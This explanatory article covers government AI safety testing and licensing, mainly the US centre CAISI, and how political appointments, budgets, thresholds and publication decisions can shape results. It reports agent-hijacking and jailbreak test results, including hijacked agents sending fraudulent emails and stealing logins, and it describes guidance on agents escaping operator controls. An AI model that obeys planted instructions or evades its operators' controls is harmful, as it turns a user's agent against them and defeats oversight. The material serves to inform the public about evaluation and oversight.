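# Government-run AI safety evaluation and licensing, and their vulnerability to political control

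## Evaluation, certification and licensing of AI, and the means of political control

In government-run AI safety evaluation, public bodies test advanced AI models, usually before their public release. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They mostly test frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. The US Commerce Department runs a testing centre known as CAISI, and the British government runs the AI Security Institute, or AISI. Some governments also require official approval before release, as China does for many public AI services. No US statute requires such approval, but by July 2026 the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had both received the government's go-ahead before wide release,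 according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

Political control is influence by elected leaders or their appointees over an oversight body's findings or decisions. Public bodies answer, directly or indirectly, to politicians, who have their own interest in the outcome. A government might want a friendly company's model cleared quickly or an embarrassing finding withheld. It might also have good reasons to overrule its experts, and some political control is lawful and legitimate. How much such control can achieve depends partly on the legal weight of the testing.

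### Three kinds of oversight

Evaluation means testing a model to measure what it can do or how it behaves, with no legal consequence by itself. In international product standards the term is "testing", which the Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* defines as the "determination of one or more characteristics" of an object by a specified procedure. Somebody else has to decide whether the resulting score is good or bad.

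Certification adds to evaluation a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a set requirement. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this from a supplier's declaration, in which the company that makes the product vouches for it. The certifier must be a third party with no interest in the product's sale, but according to NIST's own training slides it does have a financial interest in the assessment, because it is paid to carry it out.

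Licensing is a legal rule that forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, without official permission. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines a licence broadly enough to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and even statutory exemptions. The test is therefore whether a developer breaks the law by going ahead without the document, whatever it is called. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term approval regulation for a scheme that clears a product for development, production and marketing, modelled on the US agencies for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Under the paper's version, the developer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before development starts.

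Evaluation, certification and licensing would have different consequences for a hypothetical AI model called Heron. Under evaluation, a government laboratory tests Heron with the developer's consent. There may be no threshold, or only one the developer chose, and the developer decides whether to respond to a bad result by repairing the model, warning users, or doing nothing. Under certification, an approved auditor tests Heron against a published standard and decides whether to certify it. The developer may still sell Heron without certification, though a hospital might refuse to use it or an insurer might refuse to cover it. Under licensing, the developer submits its evidence, the agency or a laboratory it trusts checks the model against a legal threshold, and an official grants or refuses permission. If the official refuses, Heron stays off the market until the developer fixes it or wins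 an appeal.

Real cases can fall between these forms. In de facto licensing, developers wait for official approval although no law requires it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Less than two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department used export controls to withdraw two Anthropic models from the public. Developers who saw this will probably ask the government before releasing their next model, even though the order says they don't have to.

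### Why governments test at all

Private firms do most AI safety evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the developer or by vendors it chose, whereas drug companies are not allowed to certify their own drugs. A government tester doesn't sell AI products or depend on developers for business. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-paid evaluators with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

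Governments also know things about threats that they cannot share. An intelligence service that has followed a hostile state's hackers can build a test around their methods, but it then has to keep the test secret. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, one of whose authors was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), outside evaluators currently see a model at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A legislature can require companies to give evaluators access.

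These advantages are limited because the people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work for private companies. A government may also have a political stake in a result, even when it has no commercial one.

### Where politicians can act

The legal provisions that set a regulator's independence from politics are fairly standard. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a study of regulators in seventeen Western European countries, lists the rules for appointing and removing the head and the board, politicians' power to overrule decisions, and the agency's legal status, finances and internal organisation. AI testing adds other decisions that politicians could influence, because someone must also choose the tests, set the threshold and decide what to publish.

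| Means of control | What a politician can do with it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Choose a sympathetic head, remove an unwelcome one, or let a term run out | The change and its date; rarely the real reason |
| Budget | Starve the body, or pay for one line of testing and not another | Yearly totals where a legislature votes on them; seldom the split between projects |
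| Location within a ministry | Put the testers under a minister whose main concern is trade or defence | The organisation chart; not the instructions that pass down it |
| Choice of what to test | Add or drop a risk, such as cyberattack or political bias | Test plans, if the body publishes them; a dropped test may leave no trace |
| Threshold | Raise or lower the score that triggers action | The exact figure if it stands in a law; nothing if it is classified |
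| Publication | Withhold, delay, shorten or reword a report | Whatever comes out; a gap shows only against a regular schedule |
| Final decision | Overrule the testers, or decide without them | That a model came out or did not; the grounds only where officials must give written reasons |
| Exemptions | Excuse one company, one use or one government buyer | Formal waivers, if a public list exists; informal favours hardly ever |
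| Appeal | Deny a developer any review, or route it to a loyal official | Court cases; not complaints that end in private negotiation |

Politicians seldom need to dismiss agency heads, although dismissals attract most of the attention. In the cases that Hanretty and Koop describe, few agency heads were dismissed, and most of those facing dismissal resigned first. By far the largest group were not reappointed when their terms ended. When British ministers declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading in 2000, some observers suspected it was because he had refused politically motivated demands for inquiries. Others thought he was not up to the job, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

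Political control can extend well below an agency's head. Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed this in a separate opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. He pointed out that the White House already reviews major rules from ordinary executive agencies, and that a 2025 order extended this review to many independent ones. Presidents can also reclassify staff posts as policy-making, which removes the usual protection against dismissal. A 2026 rule did this to "tens of thousands" of positions. An AI evaluation team could therefore become afraid to resist political pressure even if its director stayed in place.

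Two kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. Some only determine which models the rules cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites two examples, both based on the number of computing operations used to train a model: 10²⁶ in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Other thresholds set how much dangerous capability is too much. These are harder to defend because most risks vary continuously, and officials can't determine by measurement where to set the cutoff.

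Under Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a threshold in a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch an error. The public can see neither the test nor the threshold, so it cannot tell a technical judgement from a political one.

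The same difficulty affects the final decision. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the US executive can now hold a model back without meeting set criteria or publishing its reasons, which leaves the company with nothing to challenge in court. A bill that Anthropic has promoted would give the decision to a federal judge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, a private evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger of more than 50 people killed or injured, or of $1 billion in damage, and the department would then put the evidence before the judge. A president could still pressure the department, but could not use this route to stop a release without persuading the judge.

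### One model, two results

Suppose that Heron, the invented model, needs a licence. The test consists of 100 dangerous tasks, and a model that solves 50 or more may not go on sale. The testers first give Heron each task once, in plain words and without extra software, and it solves 42. They then try harder, with repeated attempts, better tools, more computing time, and specialists who rewrite the instructions until something works. Heron now solves 58, although the model itself has not changed.

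| Testers' effort | Tasks solved | Threshold of 40 | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 42 | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Strong | 58 | No licence | No licence | Licence |

For any threshold from 43 to 58, whether Heron passes depends only on how hard the testers try. A minister who wants Heron on the market can get it approved without falsifying anything. She can ask for the quick test, arguing that ordinary users do not try very hard, or keep the strong test and move the threshold to 60, arguing that rival products already on sale score 59. A minister who wants Heron stopped can make the equally respectable arguments that determined attackers do try hard and that a threshold of 40 is merely cautious.

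Chance adds further uncertainty to the scores. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all the dangerous tasks that the testers could have set, the usual 95 per cent margin on either score is about ten points each way. A score of 42 is then compatible with a true rate of 32 to 52 per cent, and a score of 58 with a true rate of 48 to 68 per cent. Both ranges include the threshold of 50. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, real assessments carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and there is no settled science of frontier assessment.

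Officials can also influence how a model is judged by choosing which results to publish. Suppose the office runs both tests and announces only that Heron solved 42 tasks, below the threshold of 50. The announcement would be true, but to judge it a reader would have to know how hard the testers tried, who chose the threshold and when, and whether there was another run. If Heron needed no licence, nearly all of the test's effect would come from publication. A published score of 58 might frighten customers and prompt questions from legislators, who would not react to a score they never saw. A rule that fixed the effort and threshold before anyone saw a score would remove much of this discretion, but it would also give developers a fixed target to prepare for, and the test would quickly become outdated.

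### Independence in law and in practice

Formal independence is a body's legal protection from political control. It can include a fixed term for the head, a separate budget, or removal protection, a rule that an official can lose office only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Actual independence is how far a body reaches and publishes its own conclusions in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* describes statutes as shaping actual independence without fully determining it.

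An agency can be more or less independent in practice than it is in law. No statute protects members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission from dismissal, but Gorsuch observed in his U.S. Supreme Court opinion that this had generally not prevented them from being independent until the court's ruling. Legal drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad powers on the understanding that they will rarely use them. Elsewhere, politicians habitually ignore inconvenient provisions, and Hanretty and Koop found many agency heads who left before their legal terms ended.

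Researchers cannot observe an agency's actual independence directly, so they look for outward signs. Hanretty and Koop count how often an agency's head changes within six months of a change of government, and how long heads stay in office. In Greece, after the election of March 2004, the incoming government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator. Such signs can mislead, since a head who stays in office for many years may be independent or obedient. Hanretty and Koop checked the longest-serving heads in their data and found little evidence of obedience. They conclude that formal independence matters for actual independence, as do the rule of law and the number of political actors who must agree before a government can act.

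Measures that protect a regulator from political control may worsen industry capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Funding is the clearest example. The index of formal independence that Hanretty and Koop adapt rates a regulator funded by industry fees as more independent than one funded by government grants. That ranking is sensible if the danger is a vindictive finance minister, but it should be reversed if the danger is a tester that cannot risk offending the four or five companies that pay for its laboratory. Hanretty and Koop also discuss the suggestion that dependence on industry may strengthen an agency against politicians.

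*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system on AI risk, sets out separate safeguards against capture and against state abuse. To prevent capture, it relies on cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and oversight, panels with mixed membership, and in-house technical staff. To prevent state abuse, it would limit what information officials may collect and what they may use it for, set up oversight boards, and make powers expire unless renewed.

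### The arguments for independence and for elected control

A developer may spend years and enormous sums on a model before applying for permission to release it. If the threshold can change after the money is spent, developers have little reason to trust a government's promise of fair treatment, so a government that wants investment has a reason to limit its own discretion. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, calls this the need for credible commitment. He also gives a more self-interested motive. Governments that fear losing office may hand a policy to an agency so that their successors cannot easily undo it. *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, from the Washington think tank AEI, accepts that White House review of agencies can make policy more consistent across government. But the review also ties rules to changing political priorities, which creates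 uncertainty even when the policies are sound.

People are also more likely to believe a finding if the body that made it is independent. If the head of a testing body can be fired over an unwelcome report, people have less reason to trust a reassuring one, even when it is correct. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in the U.S. Supreme Court case, wrote that certain decisions call for judgment and expertise, and should not depend on which party holds power or on whom its leaders "disfavored or owed a favor". Her examples included nuclear energy and chemical hazards. The libertarian Cato Institute fears that a president could call an AI model dangerous in order to punish a company whose products he considers "too woke".

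The argument for political control is that these decisions are about how much danger a country should accept. Testers can establish that Heron solves 58 tasks, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether 58 is too many, and voters who dislike their answer cannot vote them out. Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case on this idea of accountability. The court held that removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, was unconstitutional. On this view, the president must be able to remove those who exercise his power, because only then do they answer to him and he to the people. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also doubted that independence produces rule by neutral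 experts, and wrote that it often only makes an agency more subservient to Congress.

Elected leaders can also act quickly. A president who learns on a Friday that attackers are using a newly released model against power stations can act that weekend, whereas a commission must first assemble its members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still restrain presidents by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote in such commissions, but warns that an agency might then be unable to act quickly, or at all.

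Fast government action is not necessarily accountable. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the US restrictions on AI models in June 2026 came quickly and ended within weeks through informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard such "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rule-making. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for a threshold they have never seen. Gorsuch, who sided with the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that electoral accountability is good but wrote that "it cannot be the only thing". He worried that a company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation but would be unlikely to survive a second and a third from agencies that all answer to the same person.

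The ruling may affect evaluation and licensing differently. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can probably no longer protect members of commissions from removal if those commissions issue binding rules, decide cases or sue on the government's behalf. An AI licensing commission would almost certainly do some of those things. A body that only tests models and reports the results is less clearly affected, because the court left room for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" and declined to define where that power ends. American law might therefore allow more protection from removal for evaluators than for licensing officials, but the court did not rule on that.

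## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

CAISI resembles the kind of body whose status the court left open. It tests AI models and reports its findings, but it cannot block a model's release. Its leaders have no legal protection from removal, because Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre. The Biden administration created it under an executive order in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. A later president could therefore rename it, change its priorities or replace its head without Congress's approval, and Donald Trump's administration has done all three.

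### Three names in three years

The institute was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its tasks were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and bring interested parties together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It could not require developers to give it access to their models, so it needed their consent. OpenAI and Anthropic consented in 2024. Their agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

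Trump revoked Biden's directives on AI in his first week back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The administration now wanted the centre to help companies write voluntary standards, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and resist what it saw as excessive regulation by foreign governments.

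The centre's daily work seems to have changed less than the language used to describe it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the core function as largely unchanged: testing frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre a more consequential instruction, to publish evaluations of frontier models from China.

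In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to let the centre test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Action Plan. Five leading American developers were then taking part, all voluntarily. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports. Because of this order, the centre had by mid-October taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

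Under that name it issued guidance on 16 October, together with the NSA and CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence, on how developers can prepare for "SI control incidents". According to National Law Review, these are incidents in which an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks on its own, takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and so gets past its operator's controls. The president's vocabulary was in a technical document in under three weeks. But AI systems escaping human control is a central AI safety problem, so the centre was still doing at least some safety work after "safety" was dropped from its name in 2025.

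### How the centre tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in detail how the centre tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers, as anyone can with an open-weight model. It used cloud services to reach the American models it tested for comparison, because their developers do not offer them for download.

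Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and may also surround them with separate software that blocks suspicious questions and answers. For its capability tests, the centre used versions of the American models with this software switched off, because a blocked task counts as a failure and a good filter could make a dangerous model look incapable. It did not test any version with the trained refusals removed, so reports that companies supply models "without safeguards" are only partly right, at least for these tests. To measure the safeguards themselves, the centre switched the software back on, so that the American models matched the ones the public uses.

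One of the capability tests, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the patch that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The testers count how many of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent of the available milestones, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the best American model in the comparison, reached 57.2 per cent.

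Another test has the model attack a simulated company network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The network has about 20 machines, and the complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result therefore indicates a danger to small, poorly protected companies, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen at a well-defended one.

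To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, the centre sent it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which use wording that gets a model to ignore its rules. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks the testers gave it, which involve building real attacks with no malicious purpose stated.

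Small technical decisions about how a test is set up can change the scores, and decisions of the same kind determined whether Heron passed. The centre acknowledges that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and computing limits. On the mathematics tests it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

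Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the news agency AP in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the end result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way.

The May 2026 agreements also allow the centre to test models in classified environments. Outsiders can read the GLM-5.2 report and dispute its choice of prompt, but they cannot do that with a classified test.

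### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, in direct response to the AI Action Plan, the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had become popular that year. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the centre had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

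The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

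The differences in security were much larger. The centre tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for somebody else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

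The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, and the pattern held in both English and Chinese.

Politics plainly determined both the target and the presentation. Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which none of the 19 benchmarks could establish. For example, a company that wants a cheap model to summarise public documents on its own computers has little to fear from hijacked email agents, and the report's figures would help it recognise this.

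It is harder to tell whether politics influenced the findings. Some of the choices favoured the administration's message. The cost result appears under a heading claiming that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the figure beneath it covers only one model. The questions about Communist Party narratives were bound to embarrass a Chinese developer, which must obey Chinese censorship. NIST's list of key findings includes no similar test on subjects sensitive in Washington.

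The security comparison may also have been uneven. In its later report on GLM-5.2, the centre says that it runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and that the developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. If it tested DeepSeek the same way in 2025, the 94 per cent figure is for the model without any filters that DeepSeek's own service might add. There is good reason to test the model this way, since criminals can download it too.

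Later reports from the same centre are the best evidence that nobody was dictating its results. In 2026 NIST published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, which put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. But the earlier result on cost had reversed, and DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model on price. The report on GLM-5.2 also gave little support to the claim that Chinese models are hopelessly insecure, since none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. Before publishing, the centre had reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

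The administration chose the subject, some of the questions and the headline, but there is no sign that it changed a result. Its choice of subject still affects what the public learns, because these reports describe in detail how Chinese models can be abused and use American models mainly for comparison.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre. He had moved across the country and given up his shares in Anthropic to take the job, but he lost the post after four days. AP reported that he was fired. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

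The dates are undisputed, but the accounts of the motive come from unnamed officials. Tom's Hardware cites Washington Post reporting that White House officials worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the administration. The month before, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk because it refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. Some officials told the Journal they thought this conflict led to the removal.

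A careful government might hesitate to let a developer's recent employee judge that developer's models, even if he has sold his shares. But that objection would apply to many qualified candidates, since most of the expertise is in the companies, and the government could easily have raised it before Burns moved house. Whatever the reason for his removal, his successors know that the White House can dismiss a director within a week, and that a connection with an unpopular company may be sufficient grounds for doing so.

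Chris Fall took over and resigned after about three months. The resignation became public on 20 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the Washington think tank CSIS (2026) announced that he had joined it as a vice president. There is much less evidence of a motive in Fall's case than in Burns's. The head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director since Fall left, and in November the post still had no permanent holder.

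### When publication stopped

The Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, but by the afternoon of 11 May, before the reported halt, the announcement had been replaced on its website by an error message. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) describes how Reuters confirmed this by checking the site itself. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. The Journal's unnamed sources later attributed it to White House officials, who were then still working on Executive Order 14409.

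Trump signed that order on 2 June. The following week the Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect. The same sources said the centre continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman, speaking on the record, praised Cairncross and said the entire administration was working closely together, but did not deny the report.

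If the halt was ever total, it did not last. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that the centre finished the assessment on 8 July and NIST released it on 17 July. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI followed on 23 July, and NIST updated it on 12 August. It appears to be the last model assessment the centre published before AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. AP's wording is slightly too broad, since the guidance on control incidents came out in October, but that guidance advises developers on their own precautions and gives no results for any model.

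The most likely sequence, then, is an instruction to stop in early June, two exceptions in July, and no further assessments after that. Both exceptions concerned Chinese models, which the Action Plan had told the centre to evaluate in public. Fall's departure doesn't explain the silence by itself, because the Kimi K3 assessment appeared three days after the news of his resignation. The official reason doesn't fit very well either. The halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. In early August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, Axios reported that the White House had met its deadline for a testing framework. The centre might have been expected to resume its assessments at about that time, but they stopped, and the administration did not publish the framework.

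A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help someone repeat the attack. That is a reason to leave out the methods, but a weak reason to withhold everything. The July report on GLM-5.2 included cyberattack scores for three of the most capable American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the government evidently considered these scores safe to release.

Officials also struggled over who would do the testing. The Journal's sources said that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight, and that other officials resented what they saw as an attempt to give the centre's work to a new group. A national security memo that the White House published in June left the centre out of its section on AI threats. OpenAI sided with the centre and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, an unusual request from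 a company whose products the centre tests. OpenAI may have trusted the centre's competence, or preferred a familiar civilian laboratory without legal powers to a security agency that might delay its releases.

According to AP, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In a related letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration was restricting access to models through what they called a "black-box" process. They asked for a public answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

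### Money and staff

The centre is small, and estimates of its budget depend on what they include. In November 2026, AP put it at $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written while Fall was still director, puts it at about $15 million for 2026. That total adds half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, to the $10 million that Congress provides. AP puts the American budget at one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer gives AISI almost six times its higher American total, or a little under $90 million, so the two comparisons roughly agree.

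AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. Still, Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. The shortage of money may be limiting what the centre finds. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' documents listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found some that the companies didn't mention, but nobody can check that while its assessments of American models remain unpublished.

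A small budget also makes political pressure easier to apply. Half of the loan provides a third of the year's funding, and the loan runs out after two years. Losing two or three senior people would matter much more to a body this size than to the Food and Drug Administration.

### Reporting to the White House

That is roughly what the administration was planning in October. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a 12 October 2026 report by the news website The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The source, a White House official, blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official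 said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre.

On 8 November AP reported that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials, who withheld their names to protect people still working there. Neither report rests on a published order, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Still, the two accounts support each other, even though the earlier one comes partly from inside the White House and presents the change as an improvement, while AP's sources are worried about it. If the Commerce official is right about the timing, White House staff had been helping to run the centre since about April, the month Burns lost his job.

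Because the arrangement is informal, the centre still officially answers to the head of NIST and through him to the Commerce Secretary. A congressional committee investigating who had shelved a report would begin with them, and they could truthfully answer that the instruction had come from somewhere else. Critics interviewed by AP fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Trump has also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions and neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

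Others told AP that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the point about prominence. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the testing had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over. The centre was then a civilian laboratory inside a standards agency, at some distance from the White House, and the main effect of that distance was that people ignored it. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer counts such links among the reasons for the institute's greater influence.

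The hope for more money is less convincing. Congress sets the centre's regular budget, and a House spending ceiling currently limits any increase to $20 million a year, even if the centre's leaders know the president well. The White House could request more or find another loan, but it could also let the current one expire.

Access to the president would be valuable if the centre's officials used it to tell him things he did not want to hear, which they might do more freely in private than in a published report. But the same arrangement would let his staff tell the testers which results were unwelcome before anyone outside had seen them. Leung's double role in London is public knowledge, whereas the reporting line in Washington is unofficial and the assessments have stopped, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is influencing the White House or the White House is influencing the centre.

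## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished testing framework

Officials cited Executive Order 14409 as their reason for halting CAISI's reports. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also assigned the most important judgement about a model to an intelligence agency. Most of the text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns ordinary cyber defence. It requires agencies to harden government networks and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The rules for frontier models are in section 3, which is less than a page long.

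### What section 3 provides

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to carry out two tasks. One was to build the classified cyber test that identifies covered frontier models and set its threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led this work, and they had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among other bodies. The NSA director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The director does not have to consult NIST, so the government's existing model testers at CAISI have no guaranteed say in whether a particular model is covered.

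The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Trusted partners receive the model early to use for defence. A power company, for example, could find and repair weak points in its systems before attackers had an equally capable model.

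The section ends with the disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize". Under this wording, section 3 creates no power to license models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls the disclaimer an "explicit prohibition", but it does not stop officials from using powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

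### The withdrawn draft

An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials had become more worried in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May some officials wanted a system that would give the government first access to new models without letting it block their release.

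The draft that reached the president in May was voluntary but reportedly gave the government 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes the cancellation to phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders. Trump said it was cancelled because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Twelve days later, he signed the 30-day version in private and without notice.

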